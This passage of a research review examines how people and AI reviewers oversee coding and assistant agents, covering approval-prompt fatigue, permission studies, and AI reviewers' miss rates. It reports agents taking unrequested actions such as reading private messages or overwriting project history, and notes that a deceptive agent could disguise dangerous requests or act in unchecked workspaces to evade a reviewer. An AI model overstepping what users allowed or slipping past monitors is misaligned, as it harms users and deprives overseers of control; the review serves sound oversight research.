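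The researchers then tried several ways of summarising finished tasks. People recognised wrong answers 39 percent of the time when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent of the time when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still carry out a step badly.

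The last study tested a new interface that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the relevant steps and screenshots. Each person judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary display. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
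| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed one (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the new interface than with the ordinary display. Their accuracy was slightly higher only because they wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one. They found errors faster with the new interface, but were also more confident about the errors they missed. All of these differences are uncertain because the study had 12 participants.

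The interface could also repeat the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly logged that it had met a requirement, the interface put a green tick beside that requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the higher confidence.

### What approval prompts achieve

Many agents ask permission before doing something that could cause damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accept 93 percent of these prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. OpenAI lets an AI reviewer answer similar requests from its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the reviewer agrees.

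| Reviewer | What the agent asks for | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users | Permission for an action | 93%, later 97% |
| Claude Code users | Approval of a plan | 61% |
| OpenAI's AI reviewer | Permission to act outside its protected workspace | About 99% |

These rates don't prove that people have stopped reading, since OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't tire, approves even more. Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on code with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

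Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most prompts with automated review, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than real users. The decline during sessions is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Some approval prompts are hard to judge even when users read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. It attributes 80 of these to users who let the agent act without asking and 31 to prompts that didn't show what a command would do, with some overlap. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

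Prompts in plain language may work better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of giving permission. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

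| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Required actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 60% | 94% |
| An AI check, which passed doubtful actions to the user | 54% | 97% |
| Rules the user had set in advance: "allow", "ask" or "never" | 40% | Similar |

The AI check sent all seven unrequested actions to the user for approval, and people still approved 46 percent of them. Setting rules in advance didn't help, because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some approvals may have been sensible. Most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they hadn't requested but might well have wanted. More than a third also let it read private messages, which is harder to explain. Yan recruited extra people only for the group that set rules, so comparisons with that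 group aren't fully random.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission requests, which suggests that people examine a proposal when they can see its purpose. But they may often reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and approving a good plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it.

Many users avoid permission prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The Decoder reports that, in an Anthropic usage study, new users automatically approved everything in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users gave the agent more autonomy. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that the main alternative to constant prompts in commercial agents is often an AI reviewer that users have little or no control over.

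*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that careless approvals could also make agents worse. Developers may train agents on users' reactions, and if tired users approve whatever sounds confident, that training will reward agents for sounding confident. The researchers describe this as a potential feedback loop and haven't measured it. Among other remedies, they suggest giving oversight to someone who doesn't benefit when the agent's work is approved. An individual user may not have such a person but could use a second AI instead.

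### AI reviewers in the user's place

An AI reviewer greatly reduces the number of actions a user has to review. In a sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 needed permission. At ten seconds each, a person would have needed two hours to review them. The AI reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to proceed after four of the seven rejections, so only three cases reached the user.

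In Anthropic's experiment, the AI reviewer also caught far more than people did, blocking 89 percent of the dangerous commands regardless of how long the session had lasted. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Letting either one block a command would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6 percent.

Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automated review. But the two groups of sessions may have involved different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

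Automated review also makes errors. In an earlier test, Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

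Users know what they meant, which the reviewer did not. This is a good reason to send them the few cases in which their consent is unclear. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That makes sense if people examine a few important actions much more carefully than the fiftieth prompt of the day, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test this. Yan's participants approved nearly half of the unrequested actions even though the AI check had reduced the number of prompts from 18 to ten.

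An AI reviewer may also check too little if it expects few errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested this by giving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 AI-written briefs to review, each with nine figures about companies' finances. Some briefs contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up the source of any figure, but under its instructions each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contain an error.

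In the main test, 12 of 40 briefs (30 percent) contained an error. When the AI reviewer had the correct rate, it missed no errors. When its instructions gave the rate as 3 percent, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs and missed nine of the 12 errors. A warning to treat the 3 percent figure as unverified made little difference. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the AI noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing, and seven errors got through.

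The AI made the same calculation as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's model, but used a false figure. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so telling it to check everything would have solved the problem in this experiment, though at extra cost. When Lijo had the reviewer check 20 briefs with no planted errors, it checked every line and found nothing to correct. Using a cheaper model to write and Sonnet to review cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet do the work alone. The experiment covered only one reviewing model, and its results are not direct evidence about people.

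An AI reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that AI quickly produces more code than people can thoroughly oversee. OpenAI therefore has AI review all proposed changes to its internal code. In a presentation of the same title, Trębacz (2025) explains that the same Codex model writes and reviews the code. If the model misinterprets what a program should do when writing it, it may make the same mistake when reviewing it. Shi and colleagues found that two AI models' errors overlapped more than a person's and a model's did, and the overlap would probably be even greater when one model does both jobs.

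A deceptive agent could also evade a reviewer that checks only some actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could make a dangerous request look harmless, or act inside its protected workspace, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

AI reviewers can thus solve the part of the problem that comes from people's limited attention, but someone still has to find out how often the reviewer and the agent are wrong. Lijo calculates that a user would need to audit about 67 briefs and find no errors to be 95 percent confident that the true error rate was below 4.5 percent. This takes far less time than checking every brief for years, but the user must be able to recognise a wrong figure without relying on the AI. The user also has to repeat the audit when the model or the kind of task changes, because the old error rate may no longer apply.
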